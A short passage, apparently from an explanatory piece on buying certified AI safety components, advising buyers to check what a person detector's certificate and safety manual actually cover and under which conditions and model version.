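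A buyer should therefore ask for the certificate and its safety manual, and check which part they cover, under what conditions and for which version of the model. If the manual for a person detector covers only people standing in the aisle, the factory needs another way to protect the fitter.
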